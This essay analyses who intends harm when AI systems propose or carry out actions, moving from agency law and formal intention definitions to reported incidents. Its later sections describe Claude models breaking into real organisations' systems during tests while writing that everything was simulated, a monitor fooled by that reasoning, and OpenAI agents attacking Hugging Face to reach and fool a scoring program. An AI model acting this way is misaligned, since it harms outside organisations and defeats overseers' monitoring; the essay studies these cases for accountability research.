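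A person can only adopt what she understands. In Maoz's original example, the reviewer adopts the aim of destroying the store because it is a military target. She does not adopt the use of the hospital, because she doesn't know about it, and she permits the damage only in the sense that she could have stopped the strike. With a single click, she can therefore adopt an action under one description while unwittingly permitting it under another. Saying that "the reviewer approved the plan" does not specify which parts of it she adopted.

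Many approvals probably involve no adoption, like that of the official who clears the screen at ten to five. Some users don't even permit actions individually. Walton mentions a setting in AI coding tools, which developers call "YOLO mode", that lets the tool run commands and write files without asking for confirmation. Its users have made one decision about a series of actions they haven't seen. They may have a clear purpose for the project, but they have no intention about a particular file the tool deletes along the way.

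Software could keep track of who contributed what. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems to see how each system handled what its user wanted. They use "intent" to mean the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the system should bring about. The user may determine it alone, the system may fill it in by default, or both may shape it, as when the user picks from the system's suggestions. The systems rarely recorded these contributions, and almost never distinguished a tentative preference from a firm commitment. None of these systems were weapons, but if a targeting system kept records as limited as these, an investigator could find out who approved a strike on a hospital but not who or what proposed the hospital as a target.

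### What courts expect of an approval

Courts have long had to decide when approving another person's act makes it one's own. In agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, the person represented is the "principal" and the representative is the "agent". If an agent acts without authority and the principal later approves the act, the principal has ratified it. The act then counts as if the agent had been authorised from the start, according to the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement Third, Agency*, which the Ninth Circuit cites. In everyday speech, "ratify" can mean to approve something with little scrutiny, and Walton uses it that way, but legal ratification requires much more.

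Deborah DeMott explains in *Ratification* that, to ratify an act, the principal must know all the material facts and assent to something specific. She was the main drafter of the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, an influential summary for American courts. In one of her examples, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the same amount from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other side's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. A Colorado court held that this did not clearly follow, because the client had signed nothing stating that accepting the money would approve the deal.

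The rule about knowledge dates back to at least 1881, when the court in *Dean v. Bassett*, a California case, accepted that people are not bound by approving an act whose real nature they have misunderstood. The Judicial Council of California's current notes for judges, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, quote an earlier decision that describes ratification as "subsequent adoption". This is close to the philosophical idea, because both require the person to know what they are making their own.

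In *Kristensen v Credit Payment Servs Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western United States, considered whether a marketing company had ratified a text message when it could have asked whether the sender was obeying the law. The sender, who was working for the company, Click Media, had sent a man an unwanted text advertising loans. The court held that Click Media had not ratified the message, because it did not know that the sender was breaking the law and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. Click Media's contract required the sender to obey the law on such messages, but the National Law Review notes that this did not give Click Media a duty to check.

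The same court reached a different result a year later. Audits by USA Funds, which owned loans, had suggested that its debt collectors might be making illegal automated calls, but it said nothing and kept accepting the benefits of their work. Reed Smith (2019), a law firm, reports that the court thought this could amount to ratification and sent the case back for further proceedings. In law, a principal who ignores such warning signs has assumed the risk of not knowing.

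By analogy, the reviewer who isn't shown the hospital's role has not ratified its use. The reviewer who could have asked has assumed the risk only if there was a warning sign, and a children's hospital beside the target would seem to be one. If courts reasoned as they did about Click Media, she apparently would not have to check anything just because a supplier promised that its system obeys the laws of war. That would be a poor rule for air strikes, though it may be tolerable for text messages.

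In law too, silence is weaker evidence than a click. DeMott writes that a principal who knows all the facts but says nothing has not consented. Courts may infer consent from additional facts, such as the principal keeping the benefits or a history of dealings in which silence meant yes. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, is stricter and requires a "conscious and affirmative decision to approve". A supervisor who lets the noon strike go ahead has made no such decision unless there is evidence that she considered it.

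However, the law can make people answer for methods they didn't choose. DeMott explains that a principal who ratifies a contract also becomes liable for how the agent obtained it, including any false statements to the other party. In most legal systems, the principal can't keep the contract and disown the lies. This rule protects the other party and doesn't imply that the principal wanted anyone to lie.

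Agency law can't simply be carried over to AI. Ratification happens after the act, whereas a reviewer in the loop approves before it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains a closer match, the rule for agents who want permission to do something that would otherwise be disloyal. The agent must disclose the material facts, unless the principal has made it clear that they don't want to know them, and the principal must consent to a specific act or a specified type of act. Another difference is that the reviewer is usually an employee, so the principal would be the army or the department. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee adds that agency law presumes agents are human, and argues that it lacks the tools to deal properly with AI agents.

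The cases are still useful evidence of what a meaningful approval involves. Judges who had no interest in AI or the philosophy of action concluded that people do not normally make an act their own if they don't know what it is.

### The officer and the missile

*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, argues that accountability doesn't depend on understanding how a system reached its result: "Accountability attaches to deployment, not to introspection." A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk missile doesn't have to understand its guidance algorithm. She has to know what the missile can do, how it fails and what rules govern its use, and she is accountable for deciding to launch it with that knowledge.

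The reply objects to describing AI systems as having intentions at all, which is a separate question from what the reviewer intends. It proposes breaking military AI into small components and testing each one thoroughly. One component would estimate civilian damage, and testers would measure how often it missed some. Another would warn when information about a target was out of date. The military would publish the error rates, and each component would have to outperform the people now doing that job. The reply argues that a warning about outdated information might have prevented the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which analysts, lawyers and commanders had all approved.

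This is a good argument about accountability. If an officer knows that a system misses civilian damage in one strike out of 200, people can fairly ask why she used it near a hospital. She can answer without being able to explain any of the system's calculations. Agency law also accepts general authority of this kind. As DeMott notes, a principal who has authorised an agent in advance doesn't need to know about each transaction.

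A separate component that estimates civilian damage might also prevent the strike in Maoz's example. It should flag the danger to the hospital whether the damage is a mistake, a side effect or part of the plan. Reviewers could then refuse the strike before anyone had worked out why the system proposed it, which matters much more to the children in the hospital than a correct theory of the reviewer's intention.

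A test of how often strikes succeed would not expose the problem, though, because the system's estimate of 92 per cent may be accurate. A system that had learned to use the hospital could even score higher on such a test than one that hadn't.

The missile comparison is also imperfect. A missile's guidance algorithm determines how it reaches a target that people have already chosen, and the officer can usually ignore the details because they make no moral difference. In the hospital example, the hidden detail is how the plan achieves its effect, which is morally decisive. If a missile's guidance system worked by flying close to schools so that the enemy would hesitate to shoot it down, an officer would need to know that before launching it, even if she understood none of the mathematics. The reply could accept this by counting such behaviour among the characteristics she must know. But somebody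 would first have to discover it, so part of Maoz's case for looking inside the system still holds. The reply supports that research, as long as researchers don't assume they will find a mind.

The reply establishes very little about intention. Error rates describe many strikes, and they can't show what anyone intended by one of them. Imagine two systems that each damage a hospital in one strike out of 200, the first because its maps are poor and the second because the damage helps achieve the objective. An officer who knew only their shared error rate would be accepting the same risk with either system, but wouldn't intend the damage in either case.

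Better maps would make the first of those systems safer, but the second might damage more hospitals if its developers trained it harder to succeed. So even someone who cares only about the results has a reason to find out what a plan depends on.

### Approving a colleague's plan

People also approve one another's work on trust. A finance director signs off a budget without checking each figure, and a surgeon relies on a pathologist's report. Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* describes a similar arrangement in military targeting, where analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the target, and the commander makes the final decision. The LessWrong reply adds that commanders often rely on sanitised briefings that reduce hours of chaos to a few bullet points. If nobody thinks a commander must redo the analysts' work before taking responsibility for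 a strike, it seems unfair to demand more when software did some of the work.

This reply is right that a person can be accountable without knowing everything, since organisations could not function otherwise. A commander can properly be held accountable for trusting a particular team, for the questions she asked and for the warnings she ignored.

How far such trust is justified depends on whether the commander can find out when it is misplaced. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, says there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. A commander who doubts a colleague's report can ask how the colleague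 knows, and the answer, or the lack of one, may be revealing. If the colleague relied on AI, as the analyst did for the report on the Chinese ship, asking may not tell her much more.

A system's good record makes the problem harder. Walton points out that it is reasonable to trust a system that has nearly always been right, and that people then stop checking it, including when it is wrong. A recruiter who says "I have considered it and I trust the system" has given a reason for trusting the system, but not a reason for rejecting this applicant.

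A reviewer who approves a plan because she trusts a colleague does not necessarily share the colleague's intentions either. Suppose a human planner had designed the munitions strike to rely on damage to the hospital and left that out of the briefing. The commander approves the plan because the planner has always been reliable. Both intend to destroy the store, but only the planner intends to damage the hospital as a means of doing so. An inquiry might discipline the commander for not asking about a hospital so close to the target, but it would be wrong to conclude that she meant to harm the children.

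So Maoz's central point also holds when a person makes the plan. Approval never guaranteed that the approver shared the purpose behind a proposal. However, the inquiry can call a human planner as a witness and ask, "Why did you choose a plan that damages the hospital?" The planner might lie or refuse to answer, but the question undoubtedly applies.

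## Whether the AI system intends what it does

The question applies less clearly to software. If the targeting system includes a language model, the inquiry could ask it the same question and would get a reply, but the reply might not give the reason for the plan. Some people also doubt that software has reasons at all.

The answer would affect which fixes work. Suppose engineers add a rule against strikes that damage this hospital. If the damage was a side effect, the rule solves the problem. If the system was using the damage to keep fire crews busy, it may start proposing strikes that damage a nearby school instead.

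### Guaranteeing the effect

Some computer scientists have defined intention without mentioning minds. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that someone intends an effect if they would have acted differently had the action not influenced that effect.

The definition assumes an agent that assigns a probability to each way the world might work and a number, its utility, to each way things might turn out. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU), which is the average utility weighted by probability. Call the chosen action *a*. The "reference set" lists the alternatives to compare it with. The agent intends to affect some feature of the outcome, *O*, if there is a set of features *S* that includes *O* and meets two conditions:

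1. For at least one alternative *b* in the reference set, EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b* with *S* fixed), where "fixed" means that every feature in *S* has the value it would have had under *a*.
2. No smaller set of features taken from *S* meets condition 1.

The first condition tests whether the agent would still have a reason to prefer *a* if the effect were guaranteed whatever the agent did. The second excludes by-products. The definition uses a set because an agent can have several reasons. In one of Halpern's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it if one death were guaranteed, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither. He intended both, because he would not plant the bomb if both deaths were guaranteed.

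An agent can intend to affect something without intending the particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. So an agent intends the result *O* = *o* only if it intends to affect *O*, considers *o* a possible result of the action *a*, and expects no other possible result to be better.

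*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to machine learning. In its simplest version, an agent that does *a* intends the outcome *o* when some other action would be just as good for the agent if that action were certain to bring about *o* too.

Their full definition allows for chance. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a setting is one way that everything outside the agent's control might turn out. An agent with policy *p* intentionally causes the outcome of *O* in setting *e* if there is a set of features *Y* that includes *O*, with a set of settings for each feature, such that:

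1. *e* is among the settings for *O*;
2. some alternative policy *q* in the reference set has an expected utility at least as high as *p*'s, once each feature in *Y* takes the value *p* would have given it, in the settings for that feature;
3. no smaller selection of features or settings meets condition 2.

The settings matter when luck produces the result an agent wants. Ward and colleagues imagine a video app whose algorithm maximises viewing time, and a viewer who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't make the viewer fall asleep, but it gets its best possible result when that happens. Under Halpern's definition, the algorithm therefore intends the viewer to watch if the viewer is asleep, but has no such intention if the viewer is awake. Under the newer definition, it intends the viewer to watch only when its choice of videos makes a difference, which is surely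 right.

### The hospital in numbers

In Maoz's example, the system reports a 92 per cent chance of destroying the munitions store, because damage to the hospital draws the fire crews away. Suppose the system could instead have proposed striking a weapons workshop across town, and that its utility depends only on whether the strike succeeds, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Expected utility is then the probability of success. The figures below are invented.

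| Strike | Crews go to the hospital only if the store strike damages it | Crews go to the hospital in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Store | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Workshop | 0.80 | 0.93 |

With nothing guaranteed, the store is better, by 0.92 to 0.80. If the crews' diversion to the hospital is guaranteed, the workshop is better, by 0.93 to 0.92. The system then has no reason to choose the store, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 also holds, because the only smaller set is the empty one, and guaranteeing nothing leaves the workshop at 0.80. The system therefore intends the diversion.

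The AI system also intends the damage to the hospital. If something else were certain to damage the hospital, the crews would go there and the workshop would again reach 0.93. But if the crews made no difference to either strike, the damage would be a side effect, because the workshop would stay at 0.80 whatever happened to the hospital.

The children's deaths are harder to classify. If the crews respond to the fire, guaranteeing the deaths without the fire would leave the workshop at 0.80, so the system intends the damage but not the deaths. If the crews respond to reports of casualties, it intends the deaths too. Halpern gets a similar result for a runaway trolley that someone diverts into a man because his body will stop it. The person intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for the collision and his death, but intends to kill him if one variable covers both. Halpern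 accepts that intention depends on the model, and suggests using one variable when the person can't imagine the collision without the death. The explorers who wanted only to blow the fat man into small pieces have much the same excuse, so the old problem of redescribing a plan remains, although anyone who makes the excuse now has to write down which variables they are using.

The choice of alternatives matters just as much. Suppose the workshop would reach only 0.90 with the crews diverted. Even with the diversion guaranteed, the workshop is then worse than the store, so under Halpern's definition the system doesn't intend the diversion, although the store strike still depends on it. The same happens if the only alternative is to do nothing, since doing nothing never destroys a target. Halpern often recommends comparing an action with doing nothing, which would be a bad choice here. A negative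 result therefore doesn't prove that the damage was a side effect. An inquiry should also find out how far the store's 0.92 would fall if the crews stayed away from the hospital.

### Whether this is a category error

The calculation treats the system as if it had beliefs and preferences. Functionalists define mental states by the part they play in producing behaviour. For them, an intention is whatever combines a goal with a picture of the world and leads to action, so a computer could in principle have one.

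The critic who answered Maoz with the Tomahawk missile comparison regards this as a category error. On this view, an AI model is a statistical artefact, and it no more decides to hit a school than a thermostat wants a room to be warm. Ward and colleagues mention a related warning from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan against describing these systems with words like "believes", "knows" and "intends".

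The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between these two. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume it will work as its designer intended, as they do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they credit it with beliefs and goals and assume it will act rationally on them. The intentional stance is usually the only practical way to predict a good chess program's next move, even for its programmers. Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts what something does, there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs and goals. He thought a thermostat and a person differ in this respect only by degree.

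| View | What would have to be true of the targeting system |
|---|---|
| Functional account | Something inside it represents the effect of diverting the crews, and this led it to propose the store |
| Dennett's stance | Treating it as aiming at success, and as believing that the diversion helps, predicts its proposals well in new cases |
| Category error | Intention requires something it lacks, such as consciousness or an understanding of reasons, or its apparent goals fall apart when conditions change |

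The objection that it is a category error to attribute intentions to an AI system is a useful warning against inventing motives. The strike on the school in Minab reportedly relied on outdated information, and no hidden aim is needed to explain it. But the objection has little effect on the calculation, because a critic can accept every number in the hospital example, agree that the proposal depended on the diversion, and still refuse to call this an intention.

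Functionalists have a different problem because a system's goals may not be stable enough to count as goals. Ward and colleagues concede that their definition assumes a system that uses a causal model of its surroundings and adapts well when they change, and that it is unclear how far language models do either.

### The reasons a model gives

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act and will explain themselves afterwards if asked. Reading this text is the easiest way to look for a model's reasons, but it is not necessarily a faithful report of what produced the action. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute reports that visible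 reasoning is also becoming less informative as models improve.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because Claude kept writing that everything it reached was simulated. This explanation relied only on what Claude said it believed. In September, after finding a fourth incident and investigating further, Anthropic withdrew it and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

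In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site used by programmers. During the incident, its reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet in about 1 per cent of its actions. Investigators then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, but explained it away during the task.

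Asking the model questions didn't settle what it believed. Investigators paused the record of the incident at various points and asked the model whether its actions might harm anyone real. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was carrying on, it took that back more than half the time.

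A model answering questions about an old transcript may be more like the detective who follows Anscombe's shopper than like the shopper himself. It can read what it did and give a plausible reason, but this isn't evidence that it acted for that reason.

Stated reasons can also mislead whoever is checking. An AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, apparently because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. A human reviewer might not be fooled in the same way, but the result suggests that showing reviewers the machine's explanation could make review worse.

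### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to get around this problem by examining the model's computation. Anthropic used one tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language, and another that measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the first tool produced a description of the model's internal activity in which the surroundings were real.

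This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result only weakly suggestive. For some of the model's later answers, the tool's output also described the model as building a justification for continuing. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the output may only have described that text.

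In the hospital case, researchers would have to show that the system's representation of the fire crews raised its estimate of success and led it to prefer the store. They could, for example, suppress the representation and check whether the preference disappeared. Finding the representation alone would not be enough, because a careful system should represent the crews in order to warn the reviewer about them.

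### Changing the facts

Another approach is to change the situation and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues turn their definition of intention into such a test by observing behaviour instead of comparing utilities. In this sense, a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this behavioural definition matches the original one if the system always adapts optimally and changes policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

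They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained an AI on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of the AI, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for running there. Another version, trained with coins in many places, did change course for the coin. On the original levels, the two would have looked the same, just as a strike that uses a hospital looks the same as one that merely damages it.

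Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an early OpenAI chatbot. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 gave its first answer partly to get the user to seek help.

The test went wrong when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user about explosives. It is more likely that GPT-4 hadn't recognized that the French text was about explosives until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention of C-4 made it more likely to refuse. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee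 an outcome, but it also gave the system new information.

Anthropic ran similar experiments by editing the records of its incidents and letting the models continue from there. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Its reasoning showed that it knew the company was real, but it assumed that the exercise covered it. Investigators tested which of these beliefs mattered:

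| What they added to the record | Share of runs in which the model still accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69 per cent |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | About 67 per cent |
| A notice in the system that access was not permitted | About 23 per cent, nearly all of them only reading data |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0 per cent |

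Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none. This finding is more useful for understanding the model's reasons than a general statement that it meant well or badly.

Stronger signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Just before the model committed to publishing the software, such signs raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs. When the record included an explicit statement that the site was real, the model never continued by the original route, but in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. This pattern is more consistent with trying to finish the task than with trying to harm anyone.

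These experiments have weaknesses too. The investigators edited only part of each record, so the model might have been continuing what it had already started, and other AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic says it still trusts visible reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This caution about new methods is reasonable, but a model's own account misled the company in July.

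### What investigators called a motive

Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, by which it meant a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. But recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires being conscious of a risk, and the investigation could not establish whether Mythos 5 was. Anthropic's term therefore describes the models' conduct better than any known state of mind.

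An investigation of OpenAI's agents described motives in more detail. In July 2026, about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while they were supposed to be solving cybersecurity exercises in isolation. Many of the exercises were impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They counted every motive that an agent's reasoning seemed to express:

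| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their work, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of their exercise | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main motive seemed to be understanding or reaching the scoring program. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

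The method behind these neat figures was uncertain. AI agents did the classifying, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check it in detail. The classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers. The investigators could not question the model behind nearly all the other attackers, so they couldn't test whether its agents would still attack if given the details of the scoring program.

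Some of the behaviour supports the stated motives. One agent that had been coordinating much of the wider effort to cheat hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the exercises. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Similarly, Anscombe's would-be killer can no longer claim to be pumping in order to kill once he learns that the poison is only dye.

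The agents were also wrong about the scoring. They thought a program would read the records of their work to catch cheats, and they put much of their effort into finding ways to fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a program. An investigator who considered only what would have helped the agents could not have explained this effort, but their mistaken belief explains it. This is a good argument for Dennett's approach, even for someone who doubts that the agents believed anything in the way people do.

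### Nobody to hold to account

If investigators overcame all these difficulties and proved that the targeting system had used the hospital, they could explain the strike much better. They would know what to fix, but they would still not have found anyone to hold to account.

Halpern calculates blame without reference to intention. An agent's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome is how much more likely the chosen action made it than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent. If the store strike was certain to damage the hospital, and the workshop strike was certain not to and was no more burdensome, the degree is 1, the maximum, whether the damage was a means or a side effect. The formula works equally well for a general and a computer program, but the program, unlike the general, has no career, money or freedom to lose.

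A language model can do something like the explaining that accountability requires. When investigators first asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the company's system, it said yes in 75 per cent of its answers. When they asked who had given permission, and whether this covered a real company, it conceded every time that it had none. This clear admission came from a replay of a run that had already ended, and it had no consequences for the model.

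Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, and either may prevent further harm. But they would also repair or withdraw a faulty component, which nobody thinks has intentions, and victims would still have to go to the company for an apology or compensation. Anthropic notified the organisations its models had broken into, and California is suing OpenAI, not its agents, over the Hugging Face attack. The law can often impose such duties without deciding whether a machine intended anything.

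An organisation might welcome a finding that its system intended the harm, because the word makes the software sound like a rogue employee. In the hospital example, though, the system preferred the store only because its calculation counted nothing but success. Somebody chose that measure of success, or allowed the system to learn it, and that person can be asked why.

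## The intentions of those who set the goals and build the system

The people who set a system's goals decide what it is for and leave the particular actions to it. The person who made success the targeting system's only measure may never have heard of the hospital. A minister can order savings on benefits without naming a claimant, and a commander can send out an armed drone with only an area to patrol. If the reviewer had no purpose of their own, these people's intentions are the obvious place to look for one, but a purpose that general may not cover each thing the system does.

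### An order that names no target

Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that commanders can control an outcome even if they never authorise the particular attack. In this sense, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they could give such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if they gave it, and in none if they didn't.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable drone to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. The commander controls whether the compound is destroyed, although a machine drops the bomb. Now suppose the commander orders the drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no contact during the mission. The drone bombs an enemy truck, but in slightly different circumstances it might have bombed another truck or none under the same order. The commander therefore didn't control whether this truck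 was bombed, but did control the broader outcome of the drone going out and bombing some target or none.

Although every mission ends with either some target bombed or none, the commander has some control over the outcome because it includes sending the drone. Without the order, this drone would have endangered nobody in the region. Himmelreich concludes that the commander is answerable for taking the risk, but not responsible for the bombing of this truck as such.

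Himmelreich doesn't mean this to excuse commanders. He imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer can't control which captive dies, but is clearly still responsible. The killer wanted a death, whereas most commanders don't want their drones to hit the wrong people, so Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is risky. The climber and one ranger die. The leader wanted everyone to live and may not deserve blame, but still has to explain why the attempt was worth the risk.

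This account of answerability is convincing, but it doesn't depend on what the person giving the order intended. The United States, by contrast, has made intention central to its position at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its 2018 paper for those talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

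The paper distinguishes judgement from control. An operator who approves strikes by reflexively pressing a button might control every part of the weapon and still exercise almost no judgement. Conversely, one American system takes control of an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, as the pilot would want, and then returns control to the pilot.

Miller (2021) reports in *Command Responsibility* that the American delegation considers "meaningful human control", a phrase many other states use, too ambiguous to be helpful. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of government experts, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

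A later American paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), accepts that sometimes nobody expressly intends to strike the specific target. Soldiers lay anti-tank mines without knowing which tank will come, and a crew switches on a missile defence system before anyone has fired a missile. According to the paper, this is lawful if the commander intends to attack military objectives of that kind, the weapon picks them out reliably, the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and the commander takes feasible precautions.

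The truck example is a good test of both positions. Suppose the commander wanted to cut off supplies to the front, and the truck was carrying shells there. The commander then intended to destroy enemy supply trucks, for an understandable reason. If someone asks why the drone bombed this truck instead of the one behind it, "it came first" is a good enough answer. A general intention can cover an act that nobody specifically chose, just as someone who asks a friend to buy a loaf of bread gets what they intended whichever loaf the friend picks.

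But suppose the drone had learned that drivers slow down outside a clinic, and waited until the truck got there. The truck was still a legitimate target, so the attack arguably fits the order. The commander intended to destroy a truck, but not to do it next to the patients. A general intention covers a particular act only if the order's description includes everything that matters about the act. Similarly, if a department head orders staff to stop payments to people above the income limit, and the software picks the ones among them who are too ill to appeal, the department head's intention doesn't cover that selection.

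Himmelreich holds the commander answerable for the risk in both versions of the truck example. The American position can distinguish them, because its definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable civilian damage beyond what the commander intended. But we could not learn from either position why the drone waited. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider it too permissive to treat commanders' planning decisions as sufficient control, and the clinic example shows why someone might want more.

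Another problem is that the commander may not have made the important choice. An engineer may have trained the drone to maximise hits without counting harm to bystanders. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, on American policy, includes the people who design or approve a weapon among those who remain accountable, but the American formula about intentions mentions only commanders and operators.

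### Leaving the means unsaid

People can also leave the means out of an instruction because they would rather not mention them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how the way people instruct a machine affects their willingness to cheat. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

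The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three delegated the reports to a machine. The first of these three wrote a rule stating what to report for each of the six possible rolls. The second chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine. The third set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

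| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95 per cent |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75 per cent |
| Chose training examples | About 50 per cent |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15 per cent |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the three machine groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their results were very similar to those of the first experiment.

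Someone who writes a rule that turns every 1 into a 6 has stated the lie explicitly, while someone who turns the dial to profit has only asked for more money. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to see themselves as dishonest. This is plausible but remains an inference, because they also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

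Participants who chose profit intended the machine to lie if they understood that misreporting a die that had already landed was the only way to earn more from it. If the machine had been unable to misreport, the profit setting would have gained them nothing, so the false reports were a means to the money rather than a side effect. These participants could truthfully say that they never told the machine to lie, and they didn't intend a particular lie about, say, the seventh roll.

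Some participants may not have thought it through, and the most anyone could earn from the ten rolls was 60 cents. The goal is also much easier to interpret in a dice game than in a company. An executive who tells engineers to "reduce costs" could have many honest methods in mind. The experiments show that people who want a dishonest result are more willing to ask for it when they don't have to describe it. A vague goal is therefore poor evidence that the person who set it intended nothing objectionable, but it isn't evidence that they did.

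In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a machine, and 975 others acted as the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the study found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. A fourth study used a tax game in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. People intended machines to declare 83 per cent of the income and humans 85 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

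The agents differed much more. Across the two games, human agents obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, all since superseded, obeyed about 95 per cent of such instructions in the dice game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

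A manager with a dishonest aim used to need a subordinate who would go along with it. The subordinate might refuse, ask what exactly the manager meant, or later testify about the conversation. If a machine complies instead, nobody makes the manager spell out the aim.

### Using someone who doesn't know

Under a long-standing rule of criminal law, someone who gets another person to carry out a crime unknowingly is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. Lawyers call the person they used an innocent agent. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on a mantelpiece. The nurse's small child later gave the baby some, and the baby died. The court upheld the mother's conviction for murder.

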